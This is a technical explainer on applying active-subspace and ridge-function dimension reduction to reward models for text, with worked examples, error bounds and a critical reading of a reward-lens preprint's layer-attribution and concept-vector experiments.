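# Where global low-dimensional assumptions fail for deep reward models over text

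## What does it mean for a reward model to depend on only a few directions?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to track human preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use this score as a stand-in for human judgement and train a language model to write responses that score highly. The language model can learn to exploit blind spots in the reward model, so it matters what the score depends on.

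Nobody can tell what a reward model's score depends on by reading the weights of a network with billions of parameters. A researcher can instead assume that the score changes along only a few directions in the space of the network's inputs or internal states, and stays nearly constant along all the others. Functions with this structure are called ridge functions. If the assumption holds, the researcher can recover the directions from the network's gradients and then study a function of two or three variables instead of millions. The best-known gradient method for finding the directions, the active-subspace method, comes from engineering problems such as the drag of an aircraft wing. Text is a rather different kind of input from a wing shape, and we need exact statements of the assumption and the method to see where the difference matters.

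### From a text to a score

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and punctuation marks. The network then replaces each token with the vector it stores for that vocabulary item, called the token embedding. In a large model, an embedding has several thousand coordinates. At 4,000 coordinates per token, a prompt and response totaling 500 tokens are a point in a space of two million dimensions.

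The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. After each layer, the network holds one vector for every token position, the hidden state, which mixes information from that position with information from earlier ones. Only the hidden state at the last position can draw on the whole text. In the standard recipe, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the response ends with an end-of-text marker, and developers keep only the model's output at that marker. The model computes this output, the score, with a linear map called the reward head, which multiplies each coordinate of the final hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls this hidden state the "preference representation" because the score comes directly from it.

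Developers usually build a reward model from a trained language model by replacing the output layer that predicts the next token with a single linear layer, as in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026). The same construction works for large models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, built its reward model from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a linear predictor on the last hidden layer. A single pass over the data gave better results than longer training schedules.

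The training data consist of comparisons. For a prompt $x$ there are two responses, and a human annotator or a prompted language model has marked one of them, $y^+$, as better than the other, $y^-$. People find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one, and they do it more reliably. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns scores into predictions about such comparisons:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

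Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores tie, and 2.13 when the preferred response trails by 2. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

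The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the amount added can even vary from prompt to prompt. This means training constrains how the score differs between responses to one prompt, but not how it differs between prompts. The gradient of the score with respect to the prompt's embeddings thus partly reflects something the loss never constrained. The score is a proxy learned from comparisons, and *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions against treating it as an absolute measurement.

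### Ridge functions

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector under study and $f(\mathbf{x})$ the score. The vector can be the concatenated embeddings of a whole text or the hidden state at some layer. The mathematics is the same for both, but the number of directions the score depends on may differ.

A ridge function is a function of the form

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = g(A^T\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ has $m$ coordinates and $A$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and only $n$ columns, $n$ being smaller than $m$ and in practice much smaller. Each column of $A$ is a direction. The product $A^T\mathbf{x}$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one linear combination of the inputs per direction, and $g$ turns that short list into the output. There is no restriction on the shape of $g$, which can bend, oscillate or level off. The linearity is all in $A$. (Some authors keep the term for $n = 1$ and speak of generalized ridge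 functions when there are more directions.)

*Active Subspace Methods in Theory and Practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) gives the example $\exp(0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2)$. This function increases along the direction $(0.7, 0.3)$ and is constant along $(0.3, -0.7)$, so in rotated coordinates it depends on only one variable. An analyst who varies one input at a time will correctly conclude that both inputs matter, the first more than the second, but will miss this structure.

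If a vector $\mathbf{v}$ is at right angles to every column of $A$, then $A^T\mathbf{v} = 0$, and $f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{v}) = g(A^T\mathbf{x} + A^T\mathbf{v}) = g(A^T\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x})$, so $f$ is flat along $\mathbf{v}$. If a reward model with two million embedding coordinates depended on only three directions, one could move the input any distance along 1,999,997 independent directions and the score would not change.

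The matrix $A$ is not unique, because any other set of vectors that spans the same subspace works equally well if $g$ is changed to match. So a researcher recovers a subspace, and when $n$ is greater than one, the ridge form alone gives no reason to single out one column of $A$ and label it "politeness" or "length".

Hardly any function produced by a complicated computation satisfies the ridge equation exactly. The weaker claim is that $f(\mathbf{x}) \approx g(A^T\mathbf{x})$, with a small mean squared error over some distribution of inputs. Seshadri, Yuchi and Parks (2018), in *Dimension Reduction via Gaussian Ridge Functions*, distinguish the exact case from the approximate one and note that a differentiable function may have no active subspace. An exact ridge function is constant along the unused directions everywhere in its domain, while an approximate one is close to constant on average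 and can be far off at inputs that are rare under the chosen distribution. These rare inputs are a concern for reward models because training a language model against the score pushes it toward unusual responses with high scores.

### The gradient matrix

The gradient $\nabla f(\mathbf{x})$ is the vector of partial derivatives of $f$ at $\mathbf{x}$, and the slope of $f$ along a unit vector $\mathbf{w}$ is the inner product $\mathbf{w}^T\nabla f(\mathbf{x})$. For a ridge function, the chain rule gives $\nabla f(\mathbf{x}) = A\,\nabla g(A^T\mathbf{x})$, so every gradient is a linear combination of the columns of $A$. If there is only one direction, a single non-zero gradient is enough to identify it.

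For an approximate ridge function the gradients scatter around the subspace, and one needs a summary of many of them. The plain average is a poor summary, because a slope of $+3$ at one input cancels a slope of $-3$ at another. The active-subspace method averages the outer product of the gradient with itself:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(\mathbf{x})\,\nabla f(\mathbf{x})^T\big].$$

This gradient matrix is $m \times m$, and its $(i, j)$ entry is the average product of the $i$-th and $j$-th partial derivatives. Its usual name in machine learning is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.

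Since $C$ is symmetric and positive semidefinite, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $\mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_m$ of length one, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_m \ge 0$. An eigenvector satisfies $C\mathbf{w}_i = \lambda_i\mathbf{w}_i$. Multiply both sides by $\mathbf{w}_i^T$ and insert the definition of $C$:

$$\lambda_i = \mathbf{w}_i^T C\,\mathbf{w}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{w}_i^T\nabla f\;\nabla f^T\mathbf{w}_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{w}_i^T\nabla f)^2\big].$$

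Each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope of $f$ along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues sum to the mean squared length of the gradient, so they show how the function's total steepness divides among perpendicular directions. For differentiable functions, Constantine, Eftekhari and colleagues (2016) prove in *A near-stationary subspace for ridge approximation* that $C$ sends a vector to zero if and only if $f$ is constant along that vector throughout the region where the inputs lie.

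A small case makes this concrete. Take $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1+x_2)^2$ and draw $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently from a standard normal distribution.

- The gradient is $2(x_1+x_2)\,(1,1)^T$, so it always lies on the line through $(1,1)$.
- Its outer product with itself is $4(x_1+x_2)^2$ times the 2-by-2 matrix of ones.
- The sum $x_1+x_2$ has mean 0 and variance 2, so the average of $(x_1+x_2)^2$ is 2, and $C$ is 8 times the matrix of ones.
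- The matrix of ones has eigenvalue 2 along $(1,1)$ and eigenvalue 0 along $(1,-1)$, so the eigenvalues of $C$ are 16 and 0.

With the coordinate $y = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the function equals $2y^2$. Its slope in $y$ is $4y$, which has mean square 16, as expected.

Two simpler tools fail on this function. The average gradient is zero, because $x_1+x_2$ is positive as often as negative. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions along which the inputs vary most, can't single out a direction because the inputs vary equally in all of them. More generally, *Operator Surrogates* (2026) describes PCA as entirely agnostic to the function, since the inputs can vary greatly along a direction in which the output does not change.

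### The method, step by step

Applied to a reward model, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a sampling distribution, that is, a collection of texts, and draw $M$ inputs from it. $C$ is an average over these inputs, so it depends on the choice of texts as well as on the network.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at each input. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network per text.
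3. Form the outer product of each gradient with itself and average the $M$ results. This gives an estimate of $C$.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and sort them by size.
5. Look for a spectral gap, a large drop from one eigenvalue $\lambda_n$ to the next, with only small eigenvalues after it. The span of the first $n$ eigenvectors is the active subspace.
6. Project each input onto these eigenvectors, which reduces it to $n$ numbers.
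7. Fit a function $g$ from the $n$ numbers to the score, for instance a low-degree polynomial. A smooth regression is safer than a curve through every point, because the discarded directions still contribute some scatter.

With two million coordinates, step 3 is impossible as written, because $C$ would have four trillion entries. A standard alternative, which Kundu and Wycoff (2025) use in *Active Subspaces in Infinite Dimension*, is to work with the $M$-by-$M$ matrix of inner products between the sampled gradients. For a thousand texts, this matrix is only a thousand by a thousand. Up to the common factor $1/M$, it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the estimate of $C$, and its eigenvectors give the weights for combining the gradients into the directions we want.

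The shortcut does not remove the limit set by sample size. A thousand gradients span at most a thousand directions, so every eigenvalue of the estimate after the thousandth is exactly zero, regardless of the network. Constantine and colleagues note that, without prior knowledge of $C$, approximating a full-rank matrix takes at least as many gradients as there are coordinates, and even that may not be enough. Computing two million gradients of two million coordinates each is impractical, so the analyst assumes, without verifying it, that the spectrum falls off early.

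If the spectrum does fall off, $C$ can be estimated well from sampled texts. Kundu and Wycoff show that the expected error in the estimate shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size, as long as the gradient's length has a finite fourth moment, so halving the error takes four times as many texts. *Learning the subspace of variation for global optimization of functions* (2024) bounds the number of samples needed for the smallest relevant eigenvalue of the estimate to reach a chosen fraction of its true value, assuming the gradients are bounded.

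The gap in step 5 also matters for the eigenvectors. Kundu and Wycoff prove that an estimated eigenvector converges to the true one when a gap separates its eigenvalue from its neighbours. If two eigenvalues are equal, any pair of perpendicular vectors in their shared plane is equally valid, so the computed pair depends on chance variation in the sample.

In the 2016 paper, Constantine and colleagues studied how the drag of an aircraft wing section depends on 18 shape parameters. They ran a simulator 20,000 times, with each run returning the drag and its gradient in about two minutes. The subspace error fell at the predicted rate and was small where the gap between eigenvalues was large. Even eigenvectors estimated from 10 gradients were a better starting point for fitting a ridge function than a random start. The fit with a single direction could be off by roughly 25% at individual points,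 which they thought was possibly too crude for predicting the drag of a given shape. But the plot still showed drag rising steadily along that direction across the whole range of shapes. An approximate ridge function with such a clear trend and a known amount of error would also be useful for analyzing a reward model.

### How large the error can be

Suppose the analyst keeps the first $n$ eigenvectors. Call the kept coordinates $\mathbf{y}$ and the discarded ones $\mathbf{z}$. The best guess at the score from $\mathbf{y}$ alone, in the sense of mean squared error, is the average of $f$ over all inputs that share that $\mathbf{y}$. Write $F$ for this best function of the kept coordinates. The central theorem of the method, from Constantine and colleagues in 2013, is

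$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-F)^2\big] \le C_P\,(\lambda_{n+1} + \dots + \lambda_m).$$

The mean squared error is at most a constant $C_P$ times the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. The proof uses a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function by a constant times its mean squared slope. When $\mathbf{y}$ is fixed and $\mathbf{z}$ varies, the variance of $f$ is at most $C_P$ times its mean squared slope in the discarded coordinates. Averaging over $\mathbf{y}$ turns that mean squared slope into the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

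Adding a small term to the earlier example illustrates the theorem. Suppose $f = (x_1+x_2)^2 + 0.1\,(x_1-x_2)$, with standard normal inputs as before, for which $C_P$ is 1. This function is no longer a ridge function of one direction, and the eigenvalues become 16 and 0.02. The best approximation that uses only the direction $(1,1)$ is the original function $(x_1+x_2)^2$. Its mean squared error is 0.02, which equals the theorem's bound and is about 0.25% of the variance of $f$, which is about 8.

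The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a large eigenvalue does not prove that a direction matters much. In the 2016 paper, Constantine and colleagues construct the function $5x_1 + \sin(10\pi x_2)$ as an example. The sine wave is small but very steep. Because the eigenvalues are computed from gradients, which measure steepness, $x_2$ gets an eigenvalue of $50\pi^2$, about 493 (the paper prints a numerical estimate of 526.4), while the steady climb along $x_1$ gets only 25. The method would therefore keep $x_2$ and drop $x_1$, for a mean squared error of 25, when keeping $x_1$ and dropping $x_2$ would give an error of 0.5.

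Errors in the directions themselves also cost accuracy. If the estimated eigenvectors differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$, the sum in the bound gives way to

$$\Big(\varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n} + \sqrt{\lambda_{n+1}+\dots+\lambda_m}\Big)^2.$$

The large eigenvalues now contribute to the bound, because a slight tilt puts some of the steep direction into the part the analyst discards. For $(x_1+x_2)^2$, with eigenvalues 16 and 0, a tilt of 0.1 raises the bound from 0 to 0.16.

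The 2013 paper treats the constant $C_P$ as a property of the domain and the sampling density alone. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth, 2020) showed that this is not right in general. The proof needs a Poincaré inequality for the discarded coordinates given the kept ones, and a distribution can satisfy such an inequality as a whole while this conditional version has no finite constant. $C_P$ therefore also depends on the subspace. *A function approximation algorithm using multilevel active subspaces* (2025) treats the inequality as dependent on the domain, the measure and the subspace, and *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) calls the condition a "subspace Poincaré inequality".

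For some distributions, the constant stays finite after slicing. It is 1 for a standard normal distribution, whichever subspace one keeps, and at most the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix for any other normal distribution. It is also finite on a bounded convex domain whose density stays between two positive limits. But a finite constant can still be large. If hidden states were normally distributed with a variance of 1,000 along one direction, the general guarantee would include a factor of 1,000. Rescaling that direction to unit variance reduces the constant but multiplies the squared slopes along that direction by 1,000.

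The constant can also be infinite for ordinary inputs. Teixeira Parente and colleagues take two independent exponential variables, keep the direction $(1,1)$ and discard the perpendicular one. Given the kept coordinate $y$, the discarded coordinate is uniform between $-y$ and $y$. This interval grows with $y$, and a gentle slope over a long interval adds up to a large change. The constant must be at least $y^2/12$ for every $y$, so it cannot be finite.

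They still prove a weaker bound for functions with bounded gradients, in which the sum of the discarded eigenvalues appears under a root, but it can be very loose. For their two-variable example with a cube root, gradients no longer than 1 and a discarded eigenvalue of 0.001, the bound is about 60, although the variance of such a function cannot exceed 4. The bound's constant also grows with the number of dimensions.

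All of these distributions are in one piece, but a collection of texts may well not be. Suppose the inputs form two tight clusters with empty space between them, and a function equals 0 on one cluster and 1 on the other. If the clusters are equally large, its variance is 1/4. But the function changes only in the gap, where there are no inputs, so its mean squared slope over the inputs is zero. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, and the inequality fails whatever the constant. A gradient matrix computed from these inputs would contain no information about the difference in the function's value between the clusters.

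### What the method takes for granted

The theory rests on four conditions, and a wing section meets them more comfortably than a text does.

- The domain is continuous: between any input and its neighbours there are further inputs at which the function has a meaningful value.
- The function is differentiable, and its partial derivatives have finite mean squares under the sampling distribution; for sampling guarantees and the weaker error bound, the usual proofs also assume that the gradient's length is bounded.
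- One subspace serves the whole domain, so that the directions that matter at one input are the directions that matter at all of them. A function such as $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$ breaks this condition although it depends on a single quantity, the distance from the origin, and *Surrogate to Poincaré inequalities on manifolds for dimension reduction* (2025) names functions of this type as the main limitation of linear reduction.
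- The sampling distribution is well behaved, which means that the discarded coordinates, given the kept ones, satisfy a Poincaré inequality with a constant small enough for the bound to be worth having.

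## The score comes from a linear head, so is the model not already one-dimensional?

At the very last step it is. Between the last transformer layer and the reward head, language models usually apply a normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard length. Write $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ for the hidden state after this rescaling, $\mathbf{w}$ for the weights of the reward head and $b$ for a constant. The score is then

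$$r = \mathbf{w}^T\hat{\mathbf{h}} + b.$$

The score is a ridge function of $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ with a single direction, $\mathbf{w}$. Its gradient with respect to $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is $\mathbf{w}$ for every text, so the gradient matrix is $\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^T$, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is $\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$. The approximation error is therefore zero for any choice of texts. *HARVE* (2026) relies on this linearity to remove unwanted directions from the head.

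But the same holds for any network with a linear output, whatever it has learned. A reward model with random weights would give the same spectrum, and so would one trained on shuffled preferences, so the spectrum shows only that the network ends in a linear layer.

The model evaluates the text in the layers that compute $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, before the linear head. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the embeddings or the hidden state at some earlier layer, and let $J(\mathbf{x})$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ with respect to $\mathbf{x}$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to $\mathbf{x}$ is $J(\mathbf{x})^T\mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the head's fixed weight vector. $J$ changes from text to text, so the gradients can point in many directions.

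As an extreme case, suppose the layers before the head square each of $m$ input coordinates, so that $\hat{\mathbf{h}} = (x_1^2, \dots, x_m^2)$, and every weight in the head is 1. The score depends on one direction at the last layer, but as a function of the input it is $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$, with gradient $2\mathbf{x}$. For standard normal inputs, the gradient matrix is 4 times the identity, so there is no spectral gap and all input directions matter equally. The number of directions a reward model depends on is therefore defined only for a given layer. It is one at the last layer by construction and has to be measured at any other layer.

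A single direction can also combine many concepts. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model whose head sums many features using learned weights. Each feature is meant to have a single recognisable meaning. The head is still linear and outputs one number, but that number mixes many separate considerations. An ordinary head also computes a weighted sum, but its inputs are unlabelled.

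Having only one direction at the last layer is also a design choice. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) splits preferences into components at the final linear layer. It takes the difference between the vectors for the preferred and rejected responses in each comparison, applies PCA to these differences, and uses each principal direction as a separate head. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first head follows the majority preference and the others track different aspects. A standard reward model has to compress any variety among annotators into one compromise $\mathbf{w}$.

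### What the final normalisation does to the gradient

A researcher who takes gradients one step earlier, at the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ before the normalisation, no longer gets a constant vector. A common form of normalisation is RMSNorm, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out for a language model with 7 billion parameters. It divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its $d$ coordinates, which is $\|\mathbf{h}\|/\sqrt{d}$, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. If we fold the learned scales into the head's weights and call the result $\mathbf{u}$, the score is

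$$r = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{\mathbf{u}^T\mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|} + b.$$

Only the direction of the hidden state, $\mathbf{n} = \mathbf{h}/\|\mathbf{h}\|$, affects this number. Leaving the constant factor $\sqrt{d}$ aside, the quotient rule gives the gradient:

$$\nabla\,\frac{\mathbf{u}^T\mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|} = \frac{\mathbf{u}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|} - \frac{(\mathbf{u}^T\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^3} = \frac{\mathbf{u} - (\mathbf{u}^T\mathbf{n})\,\mathbf{n}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|}.$$

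The numerator is $\mathbf{u}$ minus its component along the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, so the gradient is at right angles to $\mathbf{h}$. This is as expected, because lengthening $\mathbf{h}$ without changing its direction leaves the score unchanged.

Take $\mathbf{u} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{n} = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $\mathbf{u}^T\mathbf{n} = 0.6$, and the numerator is $(1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$. This vector points along $(0.8, -0.6)$, about 37 degrees away from $\mathbf{u}$. A text with a different hidden state would give a different tilt.

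The tilt is small when $\mathbf{u}$ is nearly perpendicular to the hidden state. A cosine of 0.6 between them tilts the gradient by 37 degrees, a cosine of 0.1 by less than 6 degrees, and a cosine of 0.01 by about half a degree. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Suppose $\mathbf{u}$ and the hidden states all have length one, and the hidden states point in every direction equally often. The gradient matrix then has the eigenvalue $1 - \frac{2}{d} + \frac{3}{d(d+2)}$ along $\mathbf{u}$ and $\frac{1}{d(d+2)}$ along every direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$. In two dimensions these are 3/8 and 1/8, so a quarter of the total steepness lies off $\mathbf{u}$. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for a model with 8 billion parameters, the other 4,095 directions together account for about 0.02% of the total.

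Real hidden states need not spread out so evenly. If they cluster around a common direction that has a sizeable component along $\mathbf{u}$, all the gradients tilt the same way. The gradient matrix still has one dominant direction, but it isn't the direction of the head's weights. The tilt grows as the score moves away from $b$, since $r - b$ equals $\sqrt{d}\,\|\mathbf{u}\|$ times the cosine between $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{h}$. So $\mathbf{u}$ describes the gradient worst for texts whose scores are far from $b$ relative to $\sqrt{d}\,\|\mathbf{u}\|$, and training a language model against the reward model pushes it toward texts with extreme scores.

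Measurements on language models suggest that the normalisation can matter in practice. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 models by replacing the varying divisor with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuning in between. They then measured how much the output of GPT-2 Small changed when they subtracted each attention head's contribution just before the final normalisation (attention heads move information between token positions). They compared this change with a linear estimate that holds the divisor fixed. In the original model, the average error of the estimate was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In the model without normalisation, the error was zero. However, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found that a linear estimate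 and the direct effects differed only in magnitude. Both findings can be right, since an estimate can be off by half and still rank the components correctly. Neither result comes from a reward model.

Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate, at earlier layers of the network. It predicts the effect of swapping one hidden state for another by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two states. They expected removing the normalisation to make this estimate more accurate, but on 480 prompts it did not. The final normalisation is thus only one of several sources of nonlinearity, and the others seem to matter more at earlier layers.

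### The head's direction at earlier layers

In a transformer, each attention sublayer and each MLP sublayer (a small network applied to each token position separately) adds its output to a running total. The hidden state before the final normalisation is therefore the sum of the embedding and these outputs. Taking the dot product of each term with $\mathbf{w}$ splits the score, up to the normalisation, into one contribution per component. If $\mathbf{w}$ were the direction that matters throughout the network, these contributions would show which components determine the score.

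*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a preprint that introduces a software library of the same name, tested this on two open reward models, each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has an ordinary head with one set of weights. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 has 19 sets, one per objective, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. For ArmoRM, the library approximates $\mathbf{w}$ by the plain average of the 19 sets. According to the paper's appendix, the projection leaves out the final normalisation, so the contributions add up to $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{h} + b$ and not quite to the score, although the paper presents the split as exact.

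In the first experiment, Nadaf applied $\mathbf{w}$ to the hidden state after every layer, using about 695 preference pairs per model from RewardBench. He recorded the depth at which the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final value. On Skywork this happened about 90% of the way through the network for all four kinds of pairs, so $\mathbf{w}$ separates preferred from rejected responses only in the last few layers. On ArmoRM the averages ranged from 64% to 78%, with much more variation between pairs.

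Earlier layers may also hold information about preference, along other directions. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of one layer, can find such directions. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained probes at each layer of several language models, and accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers. Accuracy depended most on the preference dataset, reaching over 75% on Nectar but levelling off around 60% on HH-RLHF. In reward models, *Probing Preference Representations* found that the top-most layer consistently does best. This is to be expected, because training pushes a reward model to make preference linearly readable at that layer.

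*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) gives one estimate of how much a single direction misses when a model has not been trained to represent preference along one. On HH-RLHF, a linear probe on a frozen language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, while a small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately got 64.9%. Both signals were weak, and since guessing gives 50%, the linear probe's gain over chance was about three quarters of the nonlinear network's.

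Nadaf's second experiment compared each component's contribution along $\mathbf{w}$ with its causal effect. Nadaf measured the causal effect by activation patching, which meant running the model on the preferred response, replacing one component's output with its output on the rejected response, and recording how much the score changed. The model has 32 layers with two sublayers each, so there are 64 components to rank by each measure. If the two rankings agreed perfectly, their rank correlation would be 1.

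The average rank correlation was -0.256 on Skywork and -0.027 on ArmoRM. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions along $\mathbf{w}$, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units. Under patching, the first two MLPs and the first attention sublayer had the largest effects, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09 units.

Each average covers only three preference pairs, because Nadaf used one pair for each quality dimension (helpfulness, correctness and safety). The six individual correlations range from -0.445 to +0.125. The three with p-values below 0.05 are all negative, but those p-values are calculated as if the 64 components of one network were independent observations, and they don't show whether another pair would give the same result.

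Early components have large causal effects that $\mathbf{w}$ misses because any change the first layer makes passes through 31 more layers, and the contribution along $\mathbf{w}$ counts only the part that reaches the head directly. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found a similar gap in their language model. Direct contributions correlated poorly with the effects of ablation (replacing a layer's output with its output on other prompts) in all but the late layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often compensated for part of the effect.

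Nadaf also attributes the near-zero patching effects of the late MLPs to parallel paths that compensate. This can't be true of the very last MLP, because no later layer is left to compensate. Replacing its output at the final token has to change $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{h}$ by exactly the difference between its direct contributions to the two responses. The cause may instead be that, when two responses differ in length, the library copies outputs only up to the end of the shorter one. If the preferred response is longer, its final token keeps its original values, and patching the last MLP cannot affect the score. Whatever the cause, the chain rule implies that $\mathbf{w}$ does not measure the importance of early components, and the results of McGrath and colleagues fit this. The negative sign of the correlation is much less certain.

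### Other fixed directions

Even if $\mathbf{w}$ is the wrong direction at earlier layers, a few other fixed directions might work. The most striking evidence comes from language models, where *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) used the gradient matrix to find one direction per layer for a chosen concept, such as "is a hallucination" or "is in Mandarin".

1. Collect prompts with labels for the concept. As few as 64 can be enough.
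2. Run the language model on them and store the hidden state of the last token at each layer.
3. For each layer, fit a nonlinear predictor (a kernel machine) from hidden state to label.
4. Compute the gradient matrix, or AGOP, of this predictor over the training examples.
5. Refit the predictor with a measure of distance that gives more weight to the directions with large eigenvalues, and repeat.
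6. Take the top eigenvector of the final matrix as the concept vector for that layer.

Adding a multiple of these vectors to the hidden states changes what the language model writes. Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B into other languages, into verse, and from Python into JavaScript. They ran 15 of the JavaScript programs that an automatic judge had given full marks, and 14 worked. The same vector worked across prompts. They found this surprising because nothing guarantees that adding one vector per layer will turn English into Chinese, or that a direction that tells two languages apart will also translate between them.

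The gradients in step 4 are gradients of the predictor, which Beaglehole and colleagues trained on labels for a single concept. They are not gradients of the language model's output, and no reward model is involved. The top eigenvector describes what separates the labelled prompts. A reward model could respond to hundreds of concepts, each with its own vector, so its score could depend on very many directions even if each concept has only one. Beaglehole and colleagues also note that some concepts do not have a linear representation.

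A smaller technical limit is also that the gradient matrix of $f$ is identical to that of $-f$, so an eigenvector doesn't show which way the concept increases. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) determines the sign by correlating projections with the labels. For a reward model, a researcher would similarly need the scores to know which direction along an eigenvector increases the reward.

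### Concept vectors in reward models

Nadaf tested concept vectors on Skywork and ArmoRM directly, with a simpler method. For each of six concepts, the library takes pairs of responses that differ in the concept, averages the differences between their hidden states, and scales the result to length one to get a vector $\mathbf{v}$. It then adds $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to a hidden state, for six values of $\alpha$ between -2 and 2, and fits a line to the change in the score as a function of $\alpha$. For each concept, the table gives the cosine between $\mathbf{w}$ and the concept vector, the slope of the line, and the slope divided by the cosine.

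| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | -0.052 | -0.0032 | 0.06 |
| helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
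| hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

On Skywork, the score rose in nearly perfect straight lines. Nadaf calls this a strong signal that the model locally represents the concept of agreement as a linear direction.

The ratios suggest a simpler explanation. According to the appendix, the library extracts the vectors at the final layer by default and adds them at the same layer, and the description of this experiment mentions no other choice. If Nadaf kept the default, only the normalisation and the head came after the addition. Without the normalisation, adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ would change the score by $\alpha\,\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{v}$, which is a straight line for any vector, even a random one, with a slope of $\|\mathbf{w}\|$ times the cosine. Dividing slope by cosine would then give the same number for every concept. On Skywork the six ratios lie between 2.82 and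 2.95, about as constant as one could expect with the normalisation in place. The normalisation bends the lines very little as long as the added vector, with a length of at most 2, is short compared with the hidden state.

So the straight lines most likely show that the head is linear, which we already knew. The cosines add some information, because all six Skywork vectors have cosines far above 0.016, roughly the typical value for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. But it is hard to say what the cosines measure, since confidence and hedging are close to opposites and both raise the score by similar amounts. Perhaps the examples that show a concept differ from their counterparts in some other way that Skywork rewards.

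In the same paper, Nadaf also scored pairs of responses written to differ in one property. Skywork gave lower scores to longer responses, confident responses and flattering agreement, although the verbosity, confidence and agreement vectors all raise its score. Nadaf interprets the agreement result as Skywork rewarding substantive agreement and penalising flattery. With only two or three pairs per property, these tests are not conclusive, but they show that moving a hidden state along a concept vector may be quite different from rewriting a text to have more of the concept.

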